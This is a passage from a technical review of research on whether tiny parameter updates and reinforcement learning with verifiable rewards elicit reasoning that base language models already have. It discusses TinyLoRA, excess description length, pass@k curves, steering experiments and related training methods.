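W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

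U, Σ and V come from W and describe the directions in which it acts most strongly. The main experiments used only the two strongest directions. The P matrices are small, random and fixed. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, and many layers can share them, so one number can adjust the whole network by remixing directions that the network already uses.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion parameters (described in their abstract as an 8B model), on GSM8K word problems. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces the ones that score better than the rest. The model reached 91% accuracy with 13 trained parameters and 95% with 120.

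The size of the gain is unclear. The text gives the score before training as 76%, which makes the gain 15 points, but the results table gives 88.2%, taken from an earlier paper, which would make it about 3. The table also lists exactly 76.0% for the untrained 3-billion-parameter model, so there may have been a mix-up. Alternatively, the two starting scores may come from tests with different prompts. If 88.2% is right, there was little room to improve on GSM8K, since full fine-tuning reached only 91.7%.

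Harder tests give a clearer result. For these, the researchers trained the same model on 8,523 difficult mathematics problems:

| Trained parameters | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 3.3% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 74.6% | 16.0% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 76.6% | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 78.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

Training 13 parameters recovered about two thirds of the average gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 recovered 87%. The gains are too broad to be specific to GSM8K, but all six tests are in mathematics, and Morris and colleagues warn that the result may not extend to other subjects.

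Supervised fine-tuning did much worse than reinforcement learning with small updates. On GSM8K it reached 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and it worked best with at least a million. Morris and colleagues estimate that it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning's performance.

Their explanation is that supervised fine-tuning makes the model predict every word of somebody else's solution, including choices of phrasing that don't affect whether the answer is right, so an update has to use some of its capacity for these details. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions, and the only outside information it gets is whether each one was correct, which is at most one bit per solution.

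Tan and colleagues found some support for this when they trained identical adapters on three-digit addition with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning. Both reached about 95% accuracy, but supervised fine-tuning stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, while reinforcement learning stored about 57. The researchers also planted random codes in the training data for another task. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes. Reinforcement learning stored none, because the model almost never guessed a code and so was almost never rewarded for one.

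Reinforcement learning with a tiny adapter therefore seems to strengthen answers the model already produces some of the time, which fits the evidence that base models can solve many such problems given enough attempts. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning isn't entirely fair, because the supervised model learned from solutions it hadn't written. Morris and colleagues note that training it on its own solutions might give different results.

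The training also used far more data than one might expect from the 13 parameters that stored its result. The model made four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes, so it received about 90,000 right-or-wrong grades.

Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) also reduced the data in *How Low Can You Go*. With so few parameters, they could replace reinforcement learning with a direct search. Their program tries a set of values, counts how many problems the model solves with them, and uses all the counts so far to choose the next values. With four or fewer parameters, this matched or beat GRPO. On models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, it passed GRPO's final accuracy after an average of about 2,000 answers, compared with 101,000 for GRPO. Each answer was marked right or wrong, which gives at most one bit, so the search could have learned at most about 2,000 bits. However,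 the average includes models that gained very little from GRPO, and GRPO's accuracy on those is easy to pass.

Kulkarni and colleagues also scored the models in two ways, by sampling answers at random and by always taking the most probable next token. The distinction matters for very small updates because a change that only makes a model less random will raise its sampled score but not its score under the second method, where the most probable token stays the same. Some of the gain in sampled accuracy could therefore come from less random output rather than from a skill the model had failed to use.

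### Excess description length

The number of parameters limits how much information an update can contain, but the update may contain much less. Donoway and colleagues propose a measure, excess description length (EDL), that estimates how much useful information a model took from its training examples.

Counting training in bits starts from the link between prediction and compression. If a model assigns probability p to the correct answer, its loss on that answer is −log₂ p bits. This is also the length of the shortest code that could send the answer to someone who has the same model. An answer with a probability of 25% takes 2 bits, and one with 87% takes 0.2 bits.

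To calculate EDL for a set of n examples:

1. Record the model's loss on an example before it trains on that example.
2. Train on the example, move to the next one, and continue through the whole set.
3. Add up the recorded losses.
4. Finish training, including any further passes through the data, and measure the average loss on new test examples.
5. Multiply the test loss by n and subtract the result from the sum.

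In symbols, where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i before the model trains on it and L is the final test loss,

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n·L

Suppose two people have identical copies of an untrained model and the same questions, but only one has the answers. She sends the n answers one at a time, encoding each using the model's current predictions, and both people train their copies on each answer before she sends the next. The length of the whole message is the sum of the losses. The final model would still need L bits for each new answer, so the amount the model absorbed is the length of the message minus n·L.

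Suppose a model already has the skill a task requires but needs one example to identify the task. The first of 100 answers takes 2 bits to encode, the other 99 take 0.2 bits each, and the final test loss is also 0.2 bits per answer. The total is 2 + 19.8 = 21.8 bits, and subtracting 100 × 0.2 = 20 bits leaves an EDL of 1.8 bits.

Now suppose a model has to learn the skill, and its loss falls evenly from 2 bits to 0.2 over 1,000 examples. The average loss is 1.1 bits, so the total is about 1,100 bits. Subtracting the final loss over all the examples, 1,000 × 0.2 = 200 bits, leaves about 900 bits. Both models end with the same loss, but the second learned 500 times as much information.

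EDL also grows differently as the training set gets larger. If training in these two cases had stopped earlier, and the test loss had matched the training loss at that point, the figures would be:

| Training examples | Elicitation: EDL | Per example | Teaching: EDL | Per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 bits | 0.18 | 0.09 bits | 0.009 |
| 100 | 1.8 bits | 0.018 | 9 bits | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 bits | 0.0018 | 900 bits | 0.9 |

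In elicitation, EDL per example falls steadily because later examples add nothing. In teaching, it can rise for a while before it falls. After 10 examples, the model being taught has absorbed less than the model being elicited because it has hardly learned anything yet. A low EDL therefore points to elicitation only when the model has also improved a lot.

Donoway and colleagues explain the rise with the coupon collector's problem. If a task depends on 50 separate facts and each training example shows one at random, it takes about 225 examples on average to see them all. Until then, the model fails on any facts it hasn't seen, and examples near the end can be worth more than those at the start.

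When the answers in the training data are random, EDL should be about zero. Each answer to a random four-option question takes 2 bits to encode before training, and a new one still takes 2 bits afterwards, because memorising the training answers doesn't help predict new ones. The two terms therefore cancel, however long the training takes.

A single example can bring out a whole skill when the model only needs to know which of its existing methods to use. Suppose a model could read a task in 1,024 equally likely ways, each of which gives a different answer to the first question. The correct answer then provides 10 bits of information, enough to identify the right reading. A yes-or-no answer usually provides much less. Donoway and colleagues suggest that it can give more than one bit of information about the right rule, but this happens only when the answer is surprising, and the average cannot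 exceed one bit.

### Experiments that count the bits

*Bits That Count*, presented in 2026, used EDL in experiments on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Eliciting a skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. A few bits from a single example were often enough to elicit much of the performance the model could reach.

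Donoway and colleagues summarise similar experiments with Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion, and a model trained on simple children's stories. As the training set grew, EDL per token fell steadily when a skill was latent but rose at first when it was absent. When the researchers shuffled the answers, EDL dropped almost to zero.

In the most useful experiments, researchers controlled what the model knew beforehand. In one, they first trained a model on multiplication written with the usual operator, then measured how much information it needed for the target task. The earlier training reduced that amount by a factor of about 10 to 100 and changed the task's pattern from that of teaching to that of elicitation. Because the researchers had taught the skill themselves, they knew the model had it, which is never certain with a skill from pretraining.

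This shows that relevant knowledge lowers EDL. It is less safe to infer a complete latent skill from a low EDL, because the model had learned to multiply in one notation and that was enough to lower EDL on a related task. A low EDL might therefore mean that a model has the skill, or that it has something close and needs to learn only a little more.

EDL can also help to predict when LoRA will do worse than full fine-tuning. In the experiments that Donoway and colleagues summarise, performance dropped once EDL exceeded a certain number of bits per trained parameter. This threshold was above 1 bit for teaching, but only about 0.01 to 0.1 bits for elicitation. The teaching threshold is not far from the 2 to 3.4 bits per parameter that Tan and colleagues' adapters could memorise, so the adapters used for teaching may have been running out of capacity. The adapters used for elicitation fell behind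 when they had used very little of their capacity, perhaps because a very small set of parameters often can't change the model in the right way, even when it has little information to store. Donoway and colleagues say that the reason for the thresholds is still an open question.

Another way to limit the information is to give the model no correct answers at all. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, a post on the Alignment Forum, trained base models on their own answers, which the models had made consistent with one another. With about 2,000 examples, the best version recovered 91% to 99% of the improvement from fine-tuning on correct answers, so the models could supply nearly all of that improvement themselves. With about 30,000 examples, fine-tuning on correct answers did better. The correct answers may have begun to teach the models something new, though a larger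 set of them could also just be better at eliciting what the models could already do.

### When the model learns only the format

Many tests require answers in a particular form, which a model can learn very quickly. Suppose a multiple-choice test with four options gives credit only for replies worded like "The answer is B". A base model that has never seen the test scores zero. After one training example it uses the right wording but still guesses the letter, so its score rises to 25%. The model has learned only the format and still has no knowledge of the subject, though the jump looks like the sudden release of a hidden ability.

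EDL can mislead in the same way. Suppose the wording takes 10 bits to encode in the first reply and none after that, while the letter always takes 2 bits. Over 100 examples the total is 10 + 200 = 210 bits. The final loss is 2 bits per reply, so EDL is 210 − 200 = 10 bits. This excess comes early, in the first example, as it does in elicitation.

Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the reply that contains the answer, which here is the letter. The letter takes 200 bits to encode during training and would take 200 bits afterwards, so EDL is zero. If the model had known the subject, the number of bits needed for the letter would have fallen as well.

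They also describe how learning the format can hide the fact that training is teaching a new skill. EDL per example may fall at first, while the model picks up the format, and rise later, when it starts to learn the skill. Someone who stopped after a few dozen examples would see only the fall and might conclude that the skill had been latent.

Scoring only the answer doesn't entirely remove the problem. In a multiple-choice test, choosing the letter is itself partly a matter of format, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' results on MMLU suggest. In reasoning tasks, a worked solution in the training text often gives the answer away, so the final number takes almost no bits to encode, whether or not the model could have found it.

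Format may also explain part of the 13-parameter result. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge needed for GSM8K, and that training only has to change its style, for example by making its solutions longer. Longer solutions can bring out a real skill, as they do with chain-of-thought prompts, but learning to put the final number where the marking program looks for it can raise the score without bringing out any skill. The 12-point difference between the two figures for the untrained model could mean that how the test is run matters a good deal, but the paper doesn't separate the effect of answer format from that of longer solutions.

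### Other reasons a small update might work

EDL depends on how the model is trained as well as on what it knows. In the invented elicitation case, the loss dropped to 0.2 bits after one example. With a more cautious learning rate, it might have fallen evenly over the first 50 examples instead. The sum would then be 65 bits and EDL would be 45 bits, 25 times the earlier EDL, for the same model, data and final loss. The order of the examples also affects EDL. Comparisons are meaningful only if the training procedure stays the same, and Donoway and colleagues recommend reporting how much EDL varies. They have worked out EDL only for supervised fine-tuning, so there is no EDL figure to compare with Morris and colleagues' 208 bits.

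EDL is an average over the whole test, so it is insensitive to rare skills. If a model learns a rule that saves 2 bits on 1% of the questions, the average saving is only 0.02 bits per question. Training could therefore teach a model a dangerous ability and still produce a low EDL on a broad test, so a safety tester who cares about that ability would have to build a test for it.

Morris and colleagues mention evidence that Qwen models may have seen problems similar to the test questions during pretraining. If so, the tiny update may be bringing out memorized solutions. That would still be elicitation, since 13 parameters can't contain the solutions, but the latent ability would be much narrower than mathematical reasoning. Problems written after the model's release would be a better test.

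The most extreme results also come mainly from Qwen. Morris and colleagues found that Llama models generally needed about ten times as many parameters to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. Kulkarni and colleagues tested ten models from four families. With four or fewer parameters, Qwen models improved, but the ordinary base models from the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families hardly did. These failures don't show that the other models lack the skill, because TinyLoRA can only change a model in a few randomly chosen directions. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports its pattern in several families, but with up to tens of thousands of parameters.

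In Morris and colleagues' experiments, larger Qwen models needed fewer trained parameters to get within 5% of their best performance, and the smallest updates helped only the larger models. This could be because larger models contain more latent skills, or because each trained parameter has more effect in a larger network.

The hardest objection to rule out is that a small update might combine existing parts into something new, much as a short program can do a great deal by calling functions from a large library in a new order. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) describes an adapter that could work this way. It adds 65,537 trained parameters at one layer of Qwen3-8B and leaves the original weights fixed. The adapter changes the activations at each token separately, so only the model's own layers carry information from one token to another. If the model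 then succeeds at a task that requires moving information between tokens, it must be using mechanisms from pretraining, though perhaps in a sequence it could not have produced before.

Counting bits can show that training added little, but not whether what the model had before training already counted as a capability. The same doubt applies when training a single bias vector improves a model's reports about its own internal states.

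## Evidence that reasoning is already present in base models

Training 13 parameters can improve a model's performance in mathematics, which suggests that the model already had most of the skill. A more direct test is to give the base model many attempts at each problem and count how many problems it solves at least once. If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more frequent, the base model should find the same solutions given enough attempts.

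### How checkable rewards produce a reasoning model

Researchers call reinforcement learning with automatic checks "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR). A correct final answer earns a reward of 1, and a wrong one earns 0. GRPO, the method in most of these studies, compares each reward r with the rewards of the model's other solutions to the same problem:

A = (r − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

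Training raises the probability of the tokens in solutions with a positive A and lowers it for solutions with a negative A. If two of eight solutions are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is 1.73 for each correct solution and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so A is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. With RLVR, a model can therefore learn directly only from problems it sometimes solves.

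Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not show a model how to reason, yet the model begins to write long solutions in which it checks its work and tries other approaches. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) describes a widespread belief that models discover these methods by trial and error during RLVR, much as reinforcement learning produced new strategies in Go. DeepSeek-R1 encouraged this belief because its developers also applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on worked examples.

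Base models already reflect on their work occasionally, but a first-try test score doesn't count problems they could solve on a later attempt. In one of Yue and colleagues' training runs, Qwen2.5-7B's first-try score on MATH-500 rose from 34.5% to 74.4% after 150 training steps. This gain alone doesn't show that training created the ability to reason, because the model may already have been able to solve some of those problems occasionally.

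### Counting attempts with pass@k

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A 3% chance per attempt becomes about 86% at k = 64.

Researchers don't know p, so they sample a larger number of answers, n, and count the correct ones, c. They then calculate how often a random set of k of those answers would include a correct one:

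pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If 2 of 10 answers are correct, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five contain no correct answer, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. Averaging over all possible sets gives a steadier estimate than sampling five answers once. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different scores at larger k. In an example from *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025), model A solves each problem in half of its attempts, while model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With ten attempts, A reaches 99.9% and B stays at 50%.

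*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes a model nearly certain to solve some problems and less likely to solve others. This kind of change can raise the model's first-try score while reducing the number of problems it can ever solve.

### Base models that catch up

Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained with RLVR. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, on six tests ranging from GSM8K to the AIME competition. Both versions of a model got the same prompt, without solved examples. Each version usually had 128 attempts per problem, or 1,024 on the hardest tests.

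The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models caught up when k reached the tens or hundreds, and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a test of quantitative reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in programming and in mathematics with images, although the starting models in those comparisons had already received some post-training.

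They also followed Qwen2.5-7B through one training run on problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of competition mathematics:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

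Training more than quadrupled the model's first-try score on the training problems, but slightly reduced the number it solved in 256 attempts. The trained model's first-try score was still far below what the base model could reach with many attempts.

The evidence that base models catch up with trained models is stronger than the evidence that they overtake them. Yue and colleagues say that base models score higher at large k on every benchmark, but their MATH-500 results include exceptions. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B with six different algorithms, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model at k = 256 (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%).

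Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested whether such crossings are statistically reliable. Scores at neighbouring values of k come from the same answers, so an unlucky sample can shift a long stretch of the curve. Yang therefore required evidence, accounting for all values of k together, that the trained model was ahead at one value of k and behind at a larger one. Of nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, only one passed at the usual limits on answer length, and only narrowly. None passed after correcting for the number of models tested.

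The limit on answer length can create or hide a crossing, because an unfinished answer counts as wrong. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one starting model ran out of space on 30.6% of its answers, compared with 12.2% for DeepScaleR, which was trained from it with RLVR. On the same 1,000 problems, the two models' curves didn't cross at that limit. They appeared to cross at 16,000 tokens, but only the crossing at 32,000 tokens had statistical support.

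Yang did find reliable crossings in better-controlled tests. On 1,060 competition problems with the longest limit, two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their starting model between about 10 and 60 attempts. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no reliable loss. In a separate experiment, Yang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with four versions of GRPO and gave each model up to 4,096 attempts at 3,000 new problems. All four fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind.

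These losses came from a small minority of problems. The starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After RLVR, the trained model solved one of them in 105 attempts and the other in none. On average, training improved performance on hard problems, but on 2% to 3% of the problems that the starting model could solve, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. For most of those, it still failed when Yang supplied up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution. RLVR can therefore suppress an ability as well as elicit one, and someone who tests only the trained model may miss what its base model could do.

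For elicitation, whether the base model can solve the problems the trained model solves matters more than whether the curves cross. Yue and colleagues listed the problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its starting model had solved 19 of those.

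They also measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model, and found them about as probable as the more typical of the base model's own solutions. This check covered only two AIME problems, but it is more specific than a matching final answer because it includes the reasoning.

Distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs, did extend what the base model could solve. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, and the resulting model clearly outperformed the base model at every k that Yue and colleagues tested. The pass@k of such a base model therefore still had room to rise, which makes the limited reach of RLVR more informative.

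### Twenty-nine problems and a change of format

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, identified 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, always choosing the most probable next token, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. They then sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model, which solved all 29 at least once.

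The base model solved these problems 23.5% of the time on a single attempt, and pass@k rose to 60% at k = 4 and 91% at k = 16. It could therefore already solve most of them, and always taking the most probable token had understated its ability. This is good evidence that training made existing solutions more reliable. But GSM8K is a school-level test and the model specialises in mathematics, so the result is weak evidence about harder reasoning.

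Du and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to see what changes inside a model during training. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations into many features, each active only some of the time, that people can often interpret. The team trained a single autoencoder on activations from the starting model and all its later checkpoints, so that each feature meant the same thing throughout. The starting model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions.

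The first changes were in formatting. The features that strengthened responded mainly to arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks, the start of a new step and the symbols around formulas. About 86% of the strengthening occurred in the first 50 steps of a 600-step run. Features for the objects and units in a problem weakened.

The researchers could imitate this change by adding the strengthened features to the starting model's activations:

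| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | Uses the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Starting model with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Training more than tripled the score under strict scoring, which required the correct format. When format didn't count, the gain was only about 3 points, well within the margin of error. In one example, the starting model correctly calculated the answer as 7 but left out the required tags, so the marking program marked it wrong. The trained model did essentially the same arithmetic and added the tags.

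Longer training did more. The learning rate had fallen almost to nothing by the end of the original run, which made progress appear to stop. When Du and colleagues continued for 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, accuracy in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. They call this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. Format can't explain the gain, but the extra training could still have raised the first-try score by making existing solutions more frequent.

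In another comparison, adding solved examples to a base model's prompt achieved part of the gain from training. The examples raised its GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%, nearly matching the 76.0% that the trained model scored without examples. On the harder MATH-500, they raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, about a third of the way to the trained model's 61.4%.

Du and colleagues also found a group of features that the trained model needed for arithmetic. Removing them cut its accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, even when scoring ignored format. But forcing the same features on in the base model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points that training had added. The features stayed active throughout a solution in the trained model but faded in the base model. Forcing them on at a constant level may be a poor substitute for a process that unfolds over many steps.

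### Steering by a reasoning model

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, varied the push as the solution unfolded. They built a hybrid in which a base model writes the solution and a reasoning model decides when to steer it. The method works as follows:

1. Take sentences that reasoning models wrote while answering exam questions, and use a sparse autoencoder to sort them into roughly 10 to 20 kinds of step, such as checking a result, setting a subgoal or going back to try another approach.
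2. For each kind of step, train a vector that makes the base model more likely to continue the text as the reasoning model did.
3. Let the base model write a solution while the reasoning model reads it. Where the two disagree about what comes next, use the reasoning model's activations to identify the kind of step needed and add the matching vector to the base model's activations.
4. Use a small trained network to decide how strongly to push.

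In the 2026 version of the paper, the researchers tested four base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, each paired with a reasoning model trained from it by reinforcement learning. The hybrids recovered an average of about 76% of the gap between base and reasoning models on three mathematics tests, while steering only about 5% to 12% of tokens. With the largest pair, the hybrid scored 95.5% on GSM8K, compared with 69.5% for the base model and 97.2% for the reasoning model. On MATH-500, the hybrid scored 81.8%, compared with 61.1% for the base model and 95.8% for the reasoning model.

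Reasoning models made by distillation gave very different results. The four hybrids built with them recovered an average of about 8% of the gap, and two of them did slightly worse than the base model on some tests. QwQ-32B, which had both distillation-style fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, recovered about 20%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while distillation also changes the steps themselves. Their conclusion agrees with the pass@k results for the distilled Qwen model. However, they acknowledge that their vectors might be worse at capturing what distillation teaches.

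The hybrid still gets a lot of help from the trained model, which determines where to steer and which vector to use. The researchers also used that model's text as the target when they trained the vectors and the network that sets their strength. On each of two pairs, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap, but in control experiments, choosing the kind of step at random cut this to between 20% and 28%. Steering at random moments left the smaller hybrid slightly worse than its base model and recovered 28% of the gap for the larger one. Random vectors made both worse. The experiment is good evidence that the base models could carry out the steps, but it doesn't show that they could have organised them into a solution unaided.

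Venhoff and colleagues argue that steering so few tokens can't supply enough information to produce the answers, but this doesn't follow from the number of tokens alone. With 15 kinds of step, each choice can carry up to 3.9 bits, so steering 30 tokens could convey more than 100 bits, while a three-digit answer takes only 10. General vectors for steps such as checking a result are unlikely to spell out an answer, but they could carry useful hints about the particular problem.

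Part of the gap may also come from how the researchers tested the base models. An earlier version of the paper reported a GSM8K score of 92.6% for Qwen2.5-32B, compared with about 70% in the later version. If a different test set-up can add more than 20 points, the base model may have been able to achieve some of the hybrid's GSM8K gains without the reasoning model's help.

### Changing a few tokens

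Researchers can also compare the two models' choices token by token, without changing the base model's activations. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026), the base model solved MATH-500 problems, and at each token the researchers recorded what a version trained with reinforcement learning would have chosen after the same text.

Across four pairs of models, the trained version preferred a different token from the base model at only 1% to 4% of positions. Where they differed, the trained version's choice was almost always among the base model's five most probable tokens and ranked about second on average. Akgül and colleagues report no exceptions in the text, but their results table puts them at 0.01% to 0.12% of positions. The disagreements were concentrated at positions where the base model was uncertain, which the paper calls decision points.

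They then had the base model write again, replacing its token with the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed. The base model now scored exactly as well as the trained one. This was almost guaranteed, because both models always took their most probable token, so replacing every disagreement reproduces the trained model's solution. Random replacements at the same points didn't help, which is a more useful finding. Replacing tokens only where the base model was uncertain also recovered much or all of the gain, which means that the important choices are where the base model is uncertain.

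Each change may be small, but together they can lead to a solution that the base model would hardly ever write. In a 1,000-token solution, 2% of positions is 20 choices. A base model that made each choice correctly 30% of the time would get all 20 right about three or four times in 100 billion attempts. The real odds are better, because many different sequences of choices can lead to the right answer. Still, a base model that favours every individual token may not be able to find the whole solution in a realistic number of attempts, and pass@k is a better test of whether it can.

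Akgül and colleagues used their finding to build a cheaper training method, ReasonMaxxer. The base model answers each of 150 mathematics problems 20 times, and the researchers keep 50 that received both right and wrong answers. Training makes tokens from correct solutions more probable and tokens from wrong solutions less probable at positions where the base model is uncertain about the next token. It penalises any departure from the base model at all other positions. The method trains only a LoRA adapter, which is less than 1% of the model's size, and generates no new answers during training.

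The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests and the researchers' estimates of training costs. SimpleRL-Zoo and Open-Reasoner-Zero are publicly available models trained from the same base models with reinforcement learning.

| Base model | Untrained | ReasonMaxxer | SimpleRL-Zoo | Open-Reasoner-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.2% | 28.2% ($4) | 28.7% ($200) | 24.6% ($1,200) |
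| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.1% | 47.2% ($5) | 41.0% ($600) | 48.5% ($6,300) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 35.3% | 44.0% ($25) | 40.9% ($5,737) | 43.6% ($103,000) |

The method gets little outside information. The 150 problems yield 3,000 right-or-wrong grades, or at most 3,000 bits, and all the solutions come from the base model. That seems too little to teach mathematical reasoning from nothing, so the result is strong evidence for elicitation on these tests.

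ReasonMaxxer is weaker evidence for Akgül and colleagues' claim that reinforcement learning is unnecessary. It weights its solutions with the same formula as GRPO, so it is arguably a stripped-down version of reinforcement learning. It also needs known answers and problems that the base model sometimes solves. Training on both correct and wrong solutions raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 score from 29.8% to 50.2%, compared with 39.8% when it trained only on correct ones.

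### What one correct answer in many proves

A model given many attempts can succeed by luck. On four-option questions, blind guessing finds the right answer 99% of the time within 16 attempts. Numerical answers reduce this problem but don't remove it. Dragoi and colleagues used a probability test whose questions had only 30 different answers among them, and a model without RLVR scored 100% within 8,192 attempts. Blind guessing among those 30 answers would score about 99% within 128 attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would solve about 64% of the problems within the 1,024 attempts that Yue and colleagues allowed.

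To exclude lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues removed the AIME problems that the base model could occasionally answer without showing any reasoning. This left 18 of 30 problems, and the curves looked much the same. Their programming results are harder to attribute to guessing, since a random program has almost no chance of passing a full set of tests. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) adds that once the number of attempts is large enough, more attempts rarely solve new problems. If models were mostly guessing, the number solved should keep rising until few problems remained. This argument is weakest for tests like the one with 30 possible answers, where guessing would quickly solve nearly every problem.

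When a question has few possible answers, it is better to compare a model's results with chance. *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies reasoning about medical records, counts a problem as solved only if the correct answer appears much more often than it would by guessing. For example, guessing gives about 16 correct answers in 64 attempts at a four-option question. A model could get 20 by luck, but almost certainly not 40.

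A correct answer can also follow from wrong reasoning. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and 4 of 6 for the trained model. The samples are small, but they suggest that lucky answers are not the main reason base models catch up with trained models. Dragoi and colleagues mention CoT-Pass@k, a stricter version of pass@k that requires both the reasoning and the answer to be correct.

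A valid solution that appears once in 1,000 attempts is of little use if nobody can pick it out, and a majority vote won't find it because wrong answers will be more common. Dragoi and colleagues therefore propose Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. They used five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems to compare Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with versions of it trained by reinforcement learning. At τ = 20%, the starting model solved 15% of the problems and the version trained with GRPO solved 23%. At τ = 80%, the starting model solved 1% and the GRPO version 12%. On one of these tasks, the starting model led when a single correct answer in a very large number of attempts was enough, but its lead disappeared when at least 2.5% of attempts had to be correct.

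Yue and colleagues reply that they use pass@k to find the limits of what a model can do, not to measure its practical usefulness. That reply is fair where elicitation is concerned, because training doesn't have to create a skill that already works 3% of the time, even if the skill is unreliable. Cover@τ at a high threshold measures how reliable the skill has become, which both sides expect RLVR to improve.

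A rare success is more useful when someone can check the answers. A person with tests for a program can run a model with a 3% success rate until one version passes, which takes about 33 attempts on average. Someone who wants an essay or medical advice usually has no such check. RLVR needs a check during training, but the trained model is more likely to be right on its first attempt. This makes it more useful when nobody is checking its answers, even if the base model could already produce every correct solution.

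Repeated sampling is also better at showing that an ability is present than that it is absent. If a model fails 1,024 times in a row, its success rate is probably below about 0.3%, but it could be 0.01% or zero. These two cases look the same on a pass@k curve, so tasks that the base model never solves need a different kind of experiment.

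## When reinforcement learning adds a skill the base model lacked

To test whether reinforcement learning can add a skill, researchers need a task that the model couldn't do beforehand. With public mathematics tests, they can't be sure what the model saw in pretraining. Several groups have therefore invented tasks made of simple parts. They teach a model each part, check how often it already combines them successfully, and then see whether reinforcement learning teaches it to do so.

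### Chaining invented functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 small functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct all 25 functions, one at a time. The model worked out each function's output while it could see the definition. The researchers then fine-tuned it on its correct answers with the definition removed, so it had to remember what each function did.

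In one of their test questions, the model must evaluate func_10(func_14(func_2("htoek"))). The innermost function, func_2, removes the vowels, which leaves "htk". Func_14 then doubles each letter to give "hhttkk", and func_10 alternates lower and upper case, so the answer is "hHtTkK". Before reinforcement learning, the model only alternated the case of the original string and answered "hToEk".

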